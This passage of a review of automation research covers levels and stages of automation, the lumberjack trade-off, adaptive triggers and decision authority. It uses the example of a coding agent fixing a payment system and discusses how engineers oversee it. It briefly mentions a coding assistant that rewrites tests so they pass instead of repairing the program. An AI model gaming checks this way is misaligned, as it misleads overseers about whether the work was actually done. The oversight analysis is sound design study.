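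Engineers need to stay familiar with the payment system's code because they may have to repair it at night when the agent is unavailable or has caused the problem. They may also become complacent and, after fifty good repairs, approve the fifty-first without reading it. Having to choose between several repairs makes it somewhat harder to approve one unread, though an engineer could get into the habit of always picking the first. The company might also have engineers make some payment changes entirely by hand to keep the skill.

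The secondary criteria also support automating payment changes less than test repairs. The company may have a record of hundreds of test repairs but only a handful of payment changes, and a good record on tests is little evidence of reliability on payments. The company can discard a bad test repair before anyone uses it, while a bad payment change takes money from customers. The payment system also exchanges messages with banks, which the company's test copy probably imitates imperfectly, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that a payment change works.

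The right level of automation can differ between two actions within the same stage of the same job. If the agent could release a payment repair unless the engineer vetoed it within ten minutes, a repair could go out while the engineer was asleep, which is when the company most needs someone's consent. But the company might let the agent pause payments at once and report afterwards, since each further minute of double charging does more harm and a person can easily undo the pause.

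### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Evidence suggests that more automation improves performance while everything works, but makes people worse at taking over a task when the automation fails or hands it back. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They rely mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which covered 18 experiments.

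The meta-analysis combined levels and stages into a single ranking, the degree of automation. One system ranks higher than another if it has a higher level at the same stage or also automates a later stage. The coding agent's test fix is more automated than its payment repair under this rule, because its level is higher at every stage. The rule does not rank two systems if one has a higher level at an early stage and the other has a higher level at a later stage.

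Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, then by how well people did. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two orders match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The averages were:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
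| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Better routine performance is by far the firmest of these findings. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Workload fell in six experiments but rose in two, and situation awareness fell in five and rose in two. Tau measures only how consistently one thing rises or falls with another, so these figures don't show whether people recovered a second or a minute later.

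The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments where the extra automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose or recommend actions. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments because the other four did not measure recovery. A plausible explanation for the worse recovery is that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the action themselves. Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level that gained the benefits of automation without drawbacks, and they advised keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever recovery is a serious concern. This is a reason to have the payment engineer choose between repairs.

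*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 204 university students recovered when automation failed in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close together. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would actually conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and both versions of the automation missed the same six.

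Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer (0.46 standard deviations) to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. They reported slightly lower workload, though this difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). They also trusted their automation much more (0.95 standard deviations), although both versions missed the same number of conflicts. Students may have trusted it more because it did more of the job, or trusted the other version less because it highlighted pairs that turned out to be safe.

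Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.40. A one-point rise in trust increased the odds by a factor of 1.36. This did not replicate the group's previous experiment, in which rising trust slowed recovery. The students who came to trust the automation more may have been learning to predict when it would fail. A system that changes its level of automation during use could use these ratings, but the inconsistent results make it hard to know which ones to act on.

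### Does the trade-off hold in real work?

Few of the 18 experiments studied people doing their own jobs. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, made this point in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber. Kaber had acknowledged that experiments on levels conflicted and that the existing models might not describe how people behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels and divide them more finely, partly because nobody had a better replacement. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also replied to Kaber, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of his concerns.

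Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were much more pessimistic. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. They doubted that finer levels would help, because they suspected that the concept itself was faulty.

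*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test with eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised system helped them carry out procedures, in four versions that ranged from manual to highly automated. During the procedure, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it. The operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, while their workload and handling of the failure did not change significantly.

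Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. A system that helps people manage faults and keeps working might well improve how they manage them.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they had more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
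- Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled the failure.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine performance with recovery.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion with data from two further scenarios. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data partly answer the objection about the number of crews. The objection about the valve is also weaker than it looks, because the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure and the crew did have to take over. But the larger dataset cannot make up for a questionable measure of situation awareness or the lack of a measure of routine performance.

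Their other simulator studies also give little support to the lumberjack effect. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on recovery, workload or situation awareness. Participants did not have to use the procedure system, which may have hidden its effects. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and prompted the operators to help when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of the plant, but after experts reviewed these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

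The trade-off is therefore well supported for novices doing laboratory tasks but uncertain for trained crews. The plant studies are some evidence that operators who know their plant well don't lose much of their ability to recover from failures. Accidents such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty show that experienced crews can lose track of what automation is doing, but not whether this happens more often at higher levels of automation. A company that depends on its engineers to recover from a failure would learn more by rehearsing a failure with them than by looking up its system's level of automation in a table.

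### What levels leave out

Even experts can find it hard to say what level of automation a real system has. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 1998 simulator study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by level of automation. They later tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Their methods included counting the devices' activities, adding up how long the devices were active, and subtracting the operators' manual work. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the method.

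Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had also begun with rigid levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in different combinations, which can't all be ranked from least to most automated. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

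The computer scientists Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues have a more basic objection. A level describes how the work is divided, but people and machines also depend on each other while they work. Each needs to be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. Consider two coding agents at level 7, which both act first and report afterwards. One shows its plan and progress and changes course when an engineer corrects it, while the other works silently for an hour and then hands over 4,000 lines of new code. The engineer can rescue the first agent's work far more easily.

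Automation can increase without leaving people with less control. An agent that shows its plan still does just as much of the work, and the engineer has more influence over the result. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Much of the scheme is still useful as a set of questions. Considering the four stages separately helps a designer notice that a system could gather information freely without having the authority to act on it. The differences between consent, veto and later notice are worth keeping because they determine what happens when nobody responds. The primary and secondary criteria remain a good checklist, whatever the size of the lumberjack effect. The weakest part is the idea that a single number can describe a whole system or predict how people will perform with it. Designers should also specify what people can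 see and change while the machine is working, which the levels do not cover.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels, each named for the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead. An approver steps in only when the agent needs permission or is stuck. An observer watches and can stop the agent. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a company could give a very capable agent little autonomy.

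Naming the levels after the user's role tells the user what they are supposed to do. But the levels still form a single scale, and the engineer in the payment example would have several roles, something like a collaborator when diagnosing the fault and an approver when the agent releases the repair. It would make sense to assign a role for each stage rather than one for the whole agent.

In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) depart further from the ladder. They argue that AI extends the older research on automation without invalidating it, because designers still have to decide what to automate, how much, and with what consequences for people. They describe both people and AI systems as control loops that take in information about the current state, compare it with a goal, and act to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this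 with temperature, and a writing assistant might do it by comparing a draft with a request for a more formal tone and revising the draft to match.

Schrills and Franke judge how well a person and an AI system work together at each of these three points. At the input, the two should have adequate information between them. In one example, a program uses health data to predict the resources an emergency patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need extra help. At the comparison with the goal, the person's and the system's priorities can differ but should not conflict on important aims. The output should let the two act effectively on the task. Schrills and Franke present the model as a way to organise design choices, and say that researchers have yet to test whether it predicts what users do.

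It is useful to add goals explicitly to the four stages. The coding assistant that rewrites tests instead of repairing the program may have read the right files, understood the fault and edited the code competently. Someone who checked only the information, the analysis and the action could miss that it was working towards the wrong goal.

Schrills and Franke also note that AI agents contain loops within loops. A writing agent may search the web while gathering information, decide when it has searched enough, and check its own spelling while producing a sentence. A coding agent also gathers information, decides and acts many times during one job. An engineer who approves a plan to stop the double charging may therefore authorise hundreds of smaller decisions without seeing any of them, which makes requiring consent for the whole job a weak safeguard. The company could instead require consent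 for particular actions, such as issuing refunds or altering customer records, whenever the agent is about to take them.

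## Deciding when the level of automation should change

If a company lets a coding agent work alone but requires an engineer's consent before it issues a refund, the level of automation changes during the job. The trigger is the attempted refund, which software can easily recognise. It is much harder to detect that the engineer is overloaded, the condition researchers had in mind when they first proposed adaptive automation.

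A poor trigger may change the level of automation unnecessarily, fail to change it when needed, or change it too late. It may also hand over the wrong task. Different kinds of trigger are prone to different mistakes.

### Critical events

Designers can specify an event in advance and have software change the level of automation when it occurs. The 1992 Navy study by Parasuraman and colleagues describes three versions of this approach that Barnes and Grossman proposed for electronic warfare. In an emergency, such as a missile coming within a critical range, the system acts without the pilot. In less urgent cases, it prepares everything but leaves the final decision to the pilot. It can also take over the less important displays so the pilot can concentrate on the event.

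In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski give examples from a warship's command centre, where the system steps in if an aircraft is still unidentified when it crosses a set distance from the ship, or if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain range. They call this local aiding, and it can help a crew that has overlooked a single aircraft without being overloaded. They distinguish it from global aiding, which relieves someone whose overall workload is too high.

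Rules based on critical events don't account for the person's state, so a pilot gets the same help whether busy or idle. The rules can also interact in ways that nobody foresaw. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the designers of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system kept its set of rules small so that the officer who chose them could understand their consequences.

Designers also have to anticipate the event. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could have sounded an alarm when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, but nobody had programmed it to detect the switch. The other kinds of trigger would have missed the broken cable too, because they monitor or model the person rather than the machine.

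### Measured workload

A system that measures workload takes over a task when the reading is too high and gives it back when the reading falls. This allows for differences between people. A fixed scheme designed for the average pilot gives an excellent pilot unnecessary help, while a workload measurement could show that this pilot has attention to spare.

Researchers often measure workload by adding a small secondary task, such as responding to a tone, and measuring how much people's responses slow down. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this impractical outside the laboratory. Asking people to say when they are overloaded has a similar problem, because it gives them another task when they are already too busy.

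Parasuraman and colleagues judge a measure of workload by its sensitivity and its diagnosticity. A sensitive measure responds to changes in workload, including brief ones. A diagnostic measure shows which of the person's capacities is overloaded. For example, a pilot reading several displays may be unable to watch another but still able to listen to the radio. If the measure shows only that workload is high, the system might take over the radio, which would leave the pilot with just as much to read.

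By 1992, researchers had made more progress on sensitivity than on diagnosticity. Taylor (2012) wrote in *Comparing Types of Adaptive Automation Within a Multi-tasking Environment* that most physiological measures suitable for real settings still placed workload on a single scale.

Hancock and Chignell's 1988 model is meant to explain how workload changes from moment to moment. In the model, workload depends on how far people feel they are from their goal, how long reaching it will take, and how much effort that requires in the time available. A pilot with four checks left therefore has a higher workload two minutes before landing than twenty minutes before. The model also accounts for how people manage their own workload by planning ahead, rescheduling tasks and putting some off. A system that only counted the remaining checks would therefore misjudge the workload of a pilot who had prepared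 for them earlier.

Under this model, an adaptive system estimates how far workload is from the best level and which capacities are under strain. It can then automate some subtasks, restructure the task, or redefine it. In the landing example, it might run two of the checks itself, put all four in a better order, or drop one that could wait.

Hancock's group tested the model in 1989 by having people aim at targets that kept changing size. Performance and workload ratings generally matched its predictions. But aiming at a target is much simpler than flying, and the group didn't test whether automation that used these predictions would help anyone.

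### Bodily signals

Sensors can record a user's electrical brain activity, heartbeat, pupil size and eye movements. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, still lists such measurements among the main ways to decide when automation should adapt.

These signals are attractive mainly because they are continuous. Someone supervising an automated system may think hard for several minutes without pressing a button, so there is no behaviour to measure. A system could record each pilot's signals in known conditions and compare later readings with them.

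Some signals identify the source of a user's workload more specifically than others. The P300, a brain response that occurs roughly 300 milliseconds after an event, mainly reflects perceiving and thinking rather than carrying out a response. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall as mental workload rises. It can be measured with simpler equipment than the P300, but it may reflect several sources of workload at once.

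De Greef and Arciszewski give two reasons not to use bodily signals alone. The body reacts after the workload has risen, so the system receives the information late. People also respond to harder tasks by making more effort, so even better sensors may detect strain in people who are still performing well.

A measure can also miss differences that other measures detect. Taylor used an "engagement index", which divides one band of brain activity by the sum of two others. Earlier researchers had used this index to control adaptive systems. It did not differ significantly between Taylor's conditions, although task performance and heart rate variability both differed.

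### Falling performance

A system can instead monitor how accurately or quickly someone works and provide help when the results fall below a threshold. This directly measures something that matters, but the help comes only after performance has fallen. A person who is compensating with extra effort may also seem fine until shortly before they fail.

There may also be too few results to judge by. An officer might make only a handful of important decisions in ten minutes, and nobody may know until later whether they were right. De Greef and Arciszewski deal with this by having the machine assess every ship and aircraft independently of the officer. If the two assessments differ in more and more cases, and the officer responds more slowly to alerts about the differences, the system infers that the officer is falling behind.

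This works only if the machine is usually right. When the officer correctly identifies something the machine has misclassified, the disagreement counts as evidence of poor human performance. A system that increased automation after such disagreements could exclude people just when their judgment was most useful.

### Models of the operator

Software can also predict when someone will need help without measuring them. Walden and Rouse's model treats a pilot's tasks as customers queuing for a single server, with urgent corrections to the flight path served first. Wickens's multiple-resource theory predicts that two tasks conflict more if both need the same mental resources, as when a pilot has to read two displays at once. A designer can use either model to identify combinations of tasks that are likely to overload a pilot, and have the system automate one of the tasks when such a combination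 arises.

The theory behind a model limits its accuracy, and a model of a typical pilot does not account for differences between pilots. Prediction is even harder in war, because an enemy tries to create unexpected situations.

Even a simple model, such as a count of the ships and aircraft being monitored, can distinguish large differences in workload. De Greef and Arciszewski had 18 students monitor 9, 19 or 34 ships and aircraft, with more of them behaving suspiciously in the busier scenarios. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and their average rating was significantly higher in each busier scenario. This supports using the count as a rough guide, but does not show that it can identify which officer is struggling.

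De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combine the workload model with measures of performance. In a second experiment, eight members of the Dutch navy performed clearly better when the system adapted than when it did not, but their ratings of workload and trust were no different. The triggers relied mostly on performance, so the results show little about how much the workload model added.

### Separate thresholds for raising and lowering automation

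The simplest rule for using a workload measurement is to turn an aid on when workload rises above a threshold and off when it falls below. But a successful aid reduces the workload that triggered it, so the reading falls below the threshold, the aid turns off, and the workload rises again.

Suppose a system measures workload once a minute on a scale from 0 to 100, and its aid reduces workload by 15 points. The table compares a single threshold of 70 with a rule that turns the aid on above 70 and off below 50. Each reading determines whether the aid is on in the next minute.

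| Minute | Workload without the aid | Reading with one threshold | Reading with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 (off) | 60 (off) |
| 2 | 72 | 72 (off) | 72 (off) |
| 3 | 74 | 59 (on) | 59 (on) |
| 4 | 73 | 73 (off) | 58 (on) |
| 5 | 75 | 60 (on) | 60 (on) |
| 6 | 72 | 72 (off) | 57 (on) |
| 7 | 68 | 53 (on) | 53 (on) |
| 8 | 63 | 63 (off) | 48 (on) |
| 9 | 60 | 60 (off) | 60 (off) |

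With one threshold, the aid switches six times in nine minutes, but with two it switches on once and off once. Engineers call using two thresholds this way hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off continually.

The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the relief the aid provides. If this aid reduced workload by 25 points instead of 15, the reading in the third minute would be 49 and the aid would turn off at once, despite the second threshold. But a wide gap also keeps the aid on for longer after the person could have managed without it.

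Another remedy is to wait until a reading has stayed high for some time. This prevents the system from reacting to a brief peak, but it delays help when the reading stays high.

People need time to pick up a task again, so switching a pilot quickly between automatic and manual control could harm performance, as Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in the Navy study, though they had no results yet. Taylor cites several later studies in which a change in the level of automation briefly worsened performance, workload or situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues advise giving pilots ample warning before automation hands back control, and making clear when and why control is shifting.

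### Why most switches can be false alarms

A sensor that is usually right about whether someone is overloaded can still be wrong most of the times it calls for help. Suppose it catches 85% of overloads and gives a false alarm in 15% of the readings when the person is not overloaded. If the person is overloaded 10% of the time, a thousand readings would look like this on average:

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
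|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor calls for automation | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Sensor does not | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the system switches whenever the sensor indicates overload, only 85 of its 220 switches (39%) happen when the person is overloaded. False alarms outnumber correct ones because overload is absent nine times as often as it is present.

Catching more overloads would hardly help. If the sensor caught 95% of them, 41% of its switches would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% instead would raise that figure to 65%. The figure depends just as much on how often people are overloaded. In an experiment that kept people overloaded half the time, 85% of the original sensor's switches would be right, so laboratory results could overstate how accurate its switches would be on an ordinary working day.

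Requiring two sensors to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. If both were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, 78% of the switches would be right, but the pair would catch only 72% of overloads. The errors probably would not be independent, since a person who was excited but coping could set off both a heart sensor and a brain sensor.

Whether 39% is good enough depends on what the switch does. An unnecessary switch does very little harm if it hides unimportant messages for a minute, but the same error rate would probably be unacceptable if the switch took the controls away from a pilot.

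### Early experiments: switching by the clock

The first Navy experiments did not use sensors. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) had 24 non-pilots perform three computer tasks: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four engine gauges for faults, and pumping fuel between tanks. In each half-hour session, three groups did everything manually for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then returned to manual control. Each of these groups had a different task automated, and a fourth group had no automation.

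Participants performed the tasks that remained manual 12.5% better on average while the computer did the other task, but this benefit was statistically reliable only in the first of four sessions. They still had to supervise the automated task, and noticed about 40% of the small irregularities in it. Performance did not drop significantly after the return to manual control.

The automated period always followed a manual one, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the first session. Practice could also have hidden a small drop in performance when people returned to manual control. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed such a drop. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a shorter Navy report, appears to describe the same 24 people and should not count as a second confirmation.

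In a later experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*) changed the level in the other direction. People monitored an automated engine display while doing the joystick and fuel tasks. The automation sometimes failed, and people noticed few of the failures during the first 40 minutes.

One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. A control group kept the automation throughout. Once the task was automated again, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

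This is good evidence that a period of manual work can counter complacency, but weaker evidence for measuring performance before handing the task back, because handing it back to everyone at a scheduled time also worked. Scheduled manual work is simpler to arrange and has no false alarms, though it interrupts people who were monitoring well.

### An aid that came on when people missed changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a trigger that responded to each person's performance. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot during five-minute missions. They identified targets seen by the drone, helped the robot around obstacles, answered radio messages, and pressed a key whenever an icon on a map moved.

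Eight icons moved during each mission. In the adaptive condition, the software counted how many of the first four the person had noticed. If the score was below 50%, an aid began identifying the drone's targets and continued until the end of the mission. In the static condition, the aid came on halfway through for everyone. In the manual condition, it never came on. The results for the second half of the mission, apart from the workload ratings, which covered the whole mission, were:

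| | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. The adaptive version did significantly better than the static one on icon movements and workload, but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence that adapting to the individual has a specific benefit.

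Their own account of when the aid came on makes that hard to accept. When the radio task was difficult, the adaptive aid came on for all 16 people, at the same point as the static aid. When it was easy, the aid stayed off for three people in the first round and one in the second. The adaptive condition had 64 missions, so in 60 of them people received the same help at the same time as in the static condition. Detection in the other four would have to have been more than 200 percentage points higher to raise the overall average by 15 points, which is impossible. Most of the difference must therefore have come from chance or something other than how the trigger assigned the aid.

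The threshold explains why the aid nearly always came on. In a preliminary experiment without the aid, average detection had ranged from about 9% to 44%, depending on the conditions, so most people were likely to fall below 50%. Four icons are also very few to judge someone by. A person who notices half of all movements in the long run would still have a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four and triggering the aid.

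A better test would set the threshold so that the aid came on for about half of the participants. It could then compare those participants with people who received the same amount of help at times unrelated to their performance. If the first group did better, the timing would be the likely reason.

### What 35 studies show together

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The studies compared automation that changed during use with fixed automation or manual control. Johnson reports average effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Positive numbers are improvements, so the positive figure for workload means that workload fell.

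| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not stated |

An effect of 0.50 would mean that the average person using adaptive automation had a lower workload than about 69% of those without it. The safety figure is based mostly on laboratory proxies, such as situation awareness and responses to failures, because accident rates were rarely available.

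Johnson found that triggers based on the person's state had the strongest effects, followed by critical events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. People may feel corrected by performance triggers, or worry that the system will take over whenever they make a mistake. A pilot about to recover from a small error may be annoyed to lose the controls.

None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested people's manual performance after they had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. The old claim that adaptive automation would preserve pilots' skills is therefore still almost untested.

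The meta-analysis is a short conference paper by a single author and gives only approximate estimates. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, say how much their results varied, or give figures for each kind of trigger, so readers cannot check the ranking of triggers or tell how many studies it rests on.

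Some studies compared adaptive automation with manual control, as the experiment with the drone and the robot did, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. Johnson also included systems in which the user made the changes, so the averages do not show the effect of automatic triggers alone.

Johnson discusses a study that tested both the level of automation and changes in automation over time. It seems to be Kaber and Endsley (2004), *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, although Johnson's reference list gives a different journal. According to Johnson, performance on the main task depended mostly on the level, while automating the task at intervals improved performance on a secondary monitoring task. A researcher who measured only the main task might have concluded that changing the automation over time had little effect.

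### When adaptive automation made things worse

Taylor's doctoral experiment seems to contradict Johnson's averages. Sixty students remotely operated a simulated ground vehicle. They drove it along a route, looked for armed people in its video feed, and reported when icons on a map appeared, disappeared or moved. The aid available to 29 of them drove the vehicle, while the aid available to the other 31 beeped whenever the map changed.

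Each student completed four 24-minute runs. The aid was on throughout two of them. In the other two it was adaptive, coming on after the map task became harder and going off after the task became easier. Taylor scripted the changes in advance, so no sensor was involved.

With the driving aid, students correctly identified 43.3% of the map changes when the aid was always on and 40.8% when it was adaptive. Their heart rate variability was also lower with the adaptive aid, which suggests a higher workload, though their own workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, across both aids, students were slightly better at telling armed people from harmless ones when the aid was adaptive.

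One possible reason the results differ from Johnson's is that the adaptive driving aid helped with the wrong task. The route had only eight turns and no obstacles, so driving took little effort. The difficulty came from reading the map, which the aid did not make easier. Even a perfectly accurate measure of workload would not have solved this problem unless it was also diagnostic.

The timing was also poor. Taylor built in a three-minute delay to imitate the time a real system would need to detect a change in workload. But the difficulty changed every six minutes for most of the run, so the aid was at the wrong level half the time. Students had no driving aid for the first three minutes of each later busy period and then kept it for the first three minutes of the following quiet one. A ten-second delay might have produced a different result.

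Taylor also used a demanding comparison, testing adaptive automation against automation that was always on. The adaptive runs therefore offered help for only half as long, which probably explains much of why students noticed 70.0% of map changes with adaptive beeps and 85.9% with constant ones. A study that compared adaptive beeps with no beeps might well have found a benefit.

Finally, Taylor's aids never failed, so nobody had to notice a fault or take over unexpectedly. Leaving them on all the time therefore carried none of the risk that adaptive automation is supposed to reduce. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automation did fail, and people caught more of the failures after doing the work themselves for a while.

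## Who changes the level, and how the user's intent enters

The students in Taylor's experiment had no say in when the driving aid came on or went off, and it did both three minutes late. A switch could have let them avoid the delay, but they would have had to think about the switch while reading a busy map.

Researchers use the term "decision authority" for the power to change the level of automation. A designer can give this authority to the system or the user, or split it between them. If they share it, the system can propose a change and wait for the user's consent, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale, or announce a change and make it unless the user objects, as at level 6.

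Users can also give consent in advance. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends letting soldiers who supervise drones and ground robots specify before a mission when automation should take over. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army helicopter system, already allowed this. For changes during the mission, the paper recommends starting with systems that ask permission or allow a veto, and letting automation act without permission only to protect the crew. Deciding beforehand gives people time to think, but they can only decide about conditions they foresee.

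### For and against user control

The main argument for user control is predictability. Users who change the level themselves know what changed and why, but when the system changes it, they have to work out what it detected. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a car that automatically keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in between them and the driver wrongly believes that the system is now following it, the driver may leave the braking to a system that is still measuring its distance from the original vehicle.

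The aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that adaptive systems could be unpredictable in this way. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulation studies found no loss of situation awareness, but they are unsure whether that would hold in practice. They also expect some operators, especially those proud of their manual skill, to refuse to let a computer decide when they may use that skill. And because the computer that changes the level of automation can fail, operators may have to monitor it too.

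The main argument against user control is that choosing takes effort. William Rouse pointed out that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews have mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose whether to automate a tracking task. In another, user control was less beneficial than computer control when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn automation on even when they were supposed to. User control may therefore be least effective when people most need help.

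People who have a choice of levels also make little use of it. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combined five experiments in which 154 people ran a simulated work environment with up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time, usually one of the middle levels. Most people seldom switched, and when they did, it was usually to a nearby level.

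For most of these people, adaptable automation was close to fixed automation at a level they had picked themselves. That may be sensible, since staying at a tolerable middle level saves the effort of switching. But a designer can't assume that users will raise the level whenever they are busy, or lower it to keep in practice. Choice also doesn't always improve results. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose how much the automation revealed about its workings did not make their use of it more accurate than a fixed setting did.

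### When the machine should have authority

Many designers hold that a person must always have the final say over automation. Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level scale respect this principle, but levels 6 and above can violate it, as some existing systems do. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft that warns its pilot to pull up to avoid hitting the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that emergency braking in cars can also override the driver.

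Inagaki argues that principle alone cannot settle who should have authority, and that designers should calculate the consequences. His best-known case is an engine failure during takeoff. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates for each takeoff from factors such as the aircraft's weight and runway length. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to stop.

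Inagaki's model assumes that alerts can be false, that pilots can misread them because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, and that pilots may hesitate. It compares the average loss after an alert when the pilot decides with the average loss when the computer does.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of alerts are false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert. The pilot recognises and ignores half of the false alerts, but hesitates in 10% of real failures. An unnecessary stop does 2 units of harm at low speed and 20 just below V1, where braking is more dangerous. Hesitating does no harm at low speed, but does 100 units just below V1 because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

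| Average loss per alert | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decides | 5% × 2 = 0.10 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 |
| Pilot decides | 2.5% × 2 = 0.05 | 2.5% × 20 + 9.5% × 100 = 10.0 |

The pilot is the better choice at low speed, because there is time to benefit from human judgment. Just below V1, the pilot would have to hesitate in fewer than about one in 190 real failures to do as well as the computer. But if more than half of the alerts were false, the pilot would be the better choice even at that speed.

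Inagaki's own analysis found the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft's speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

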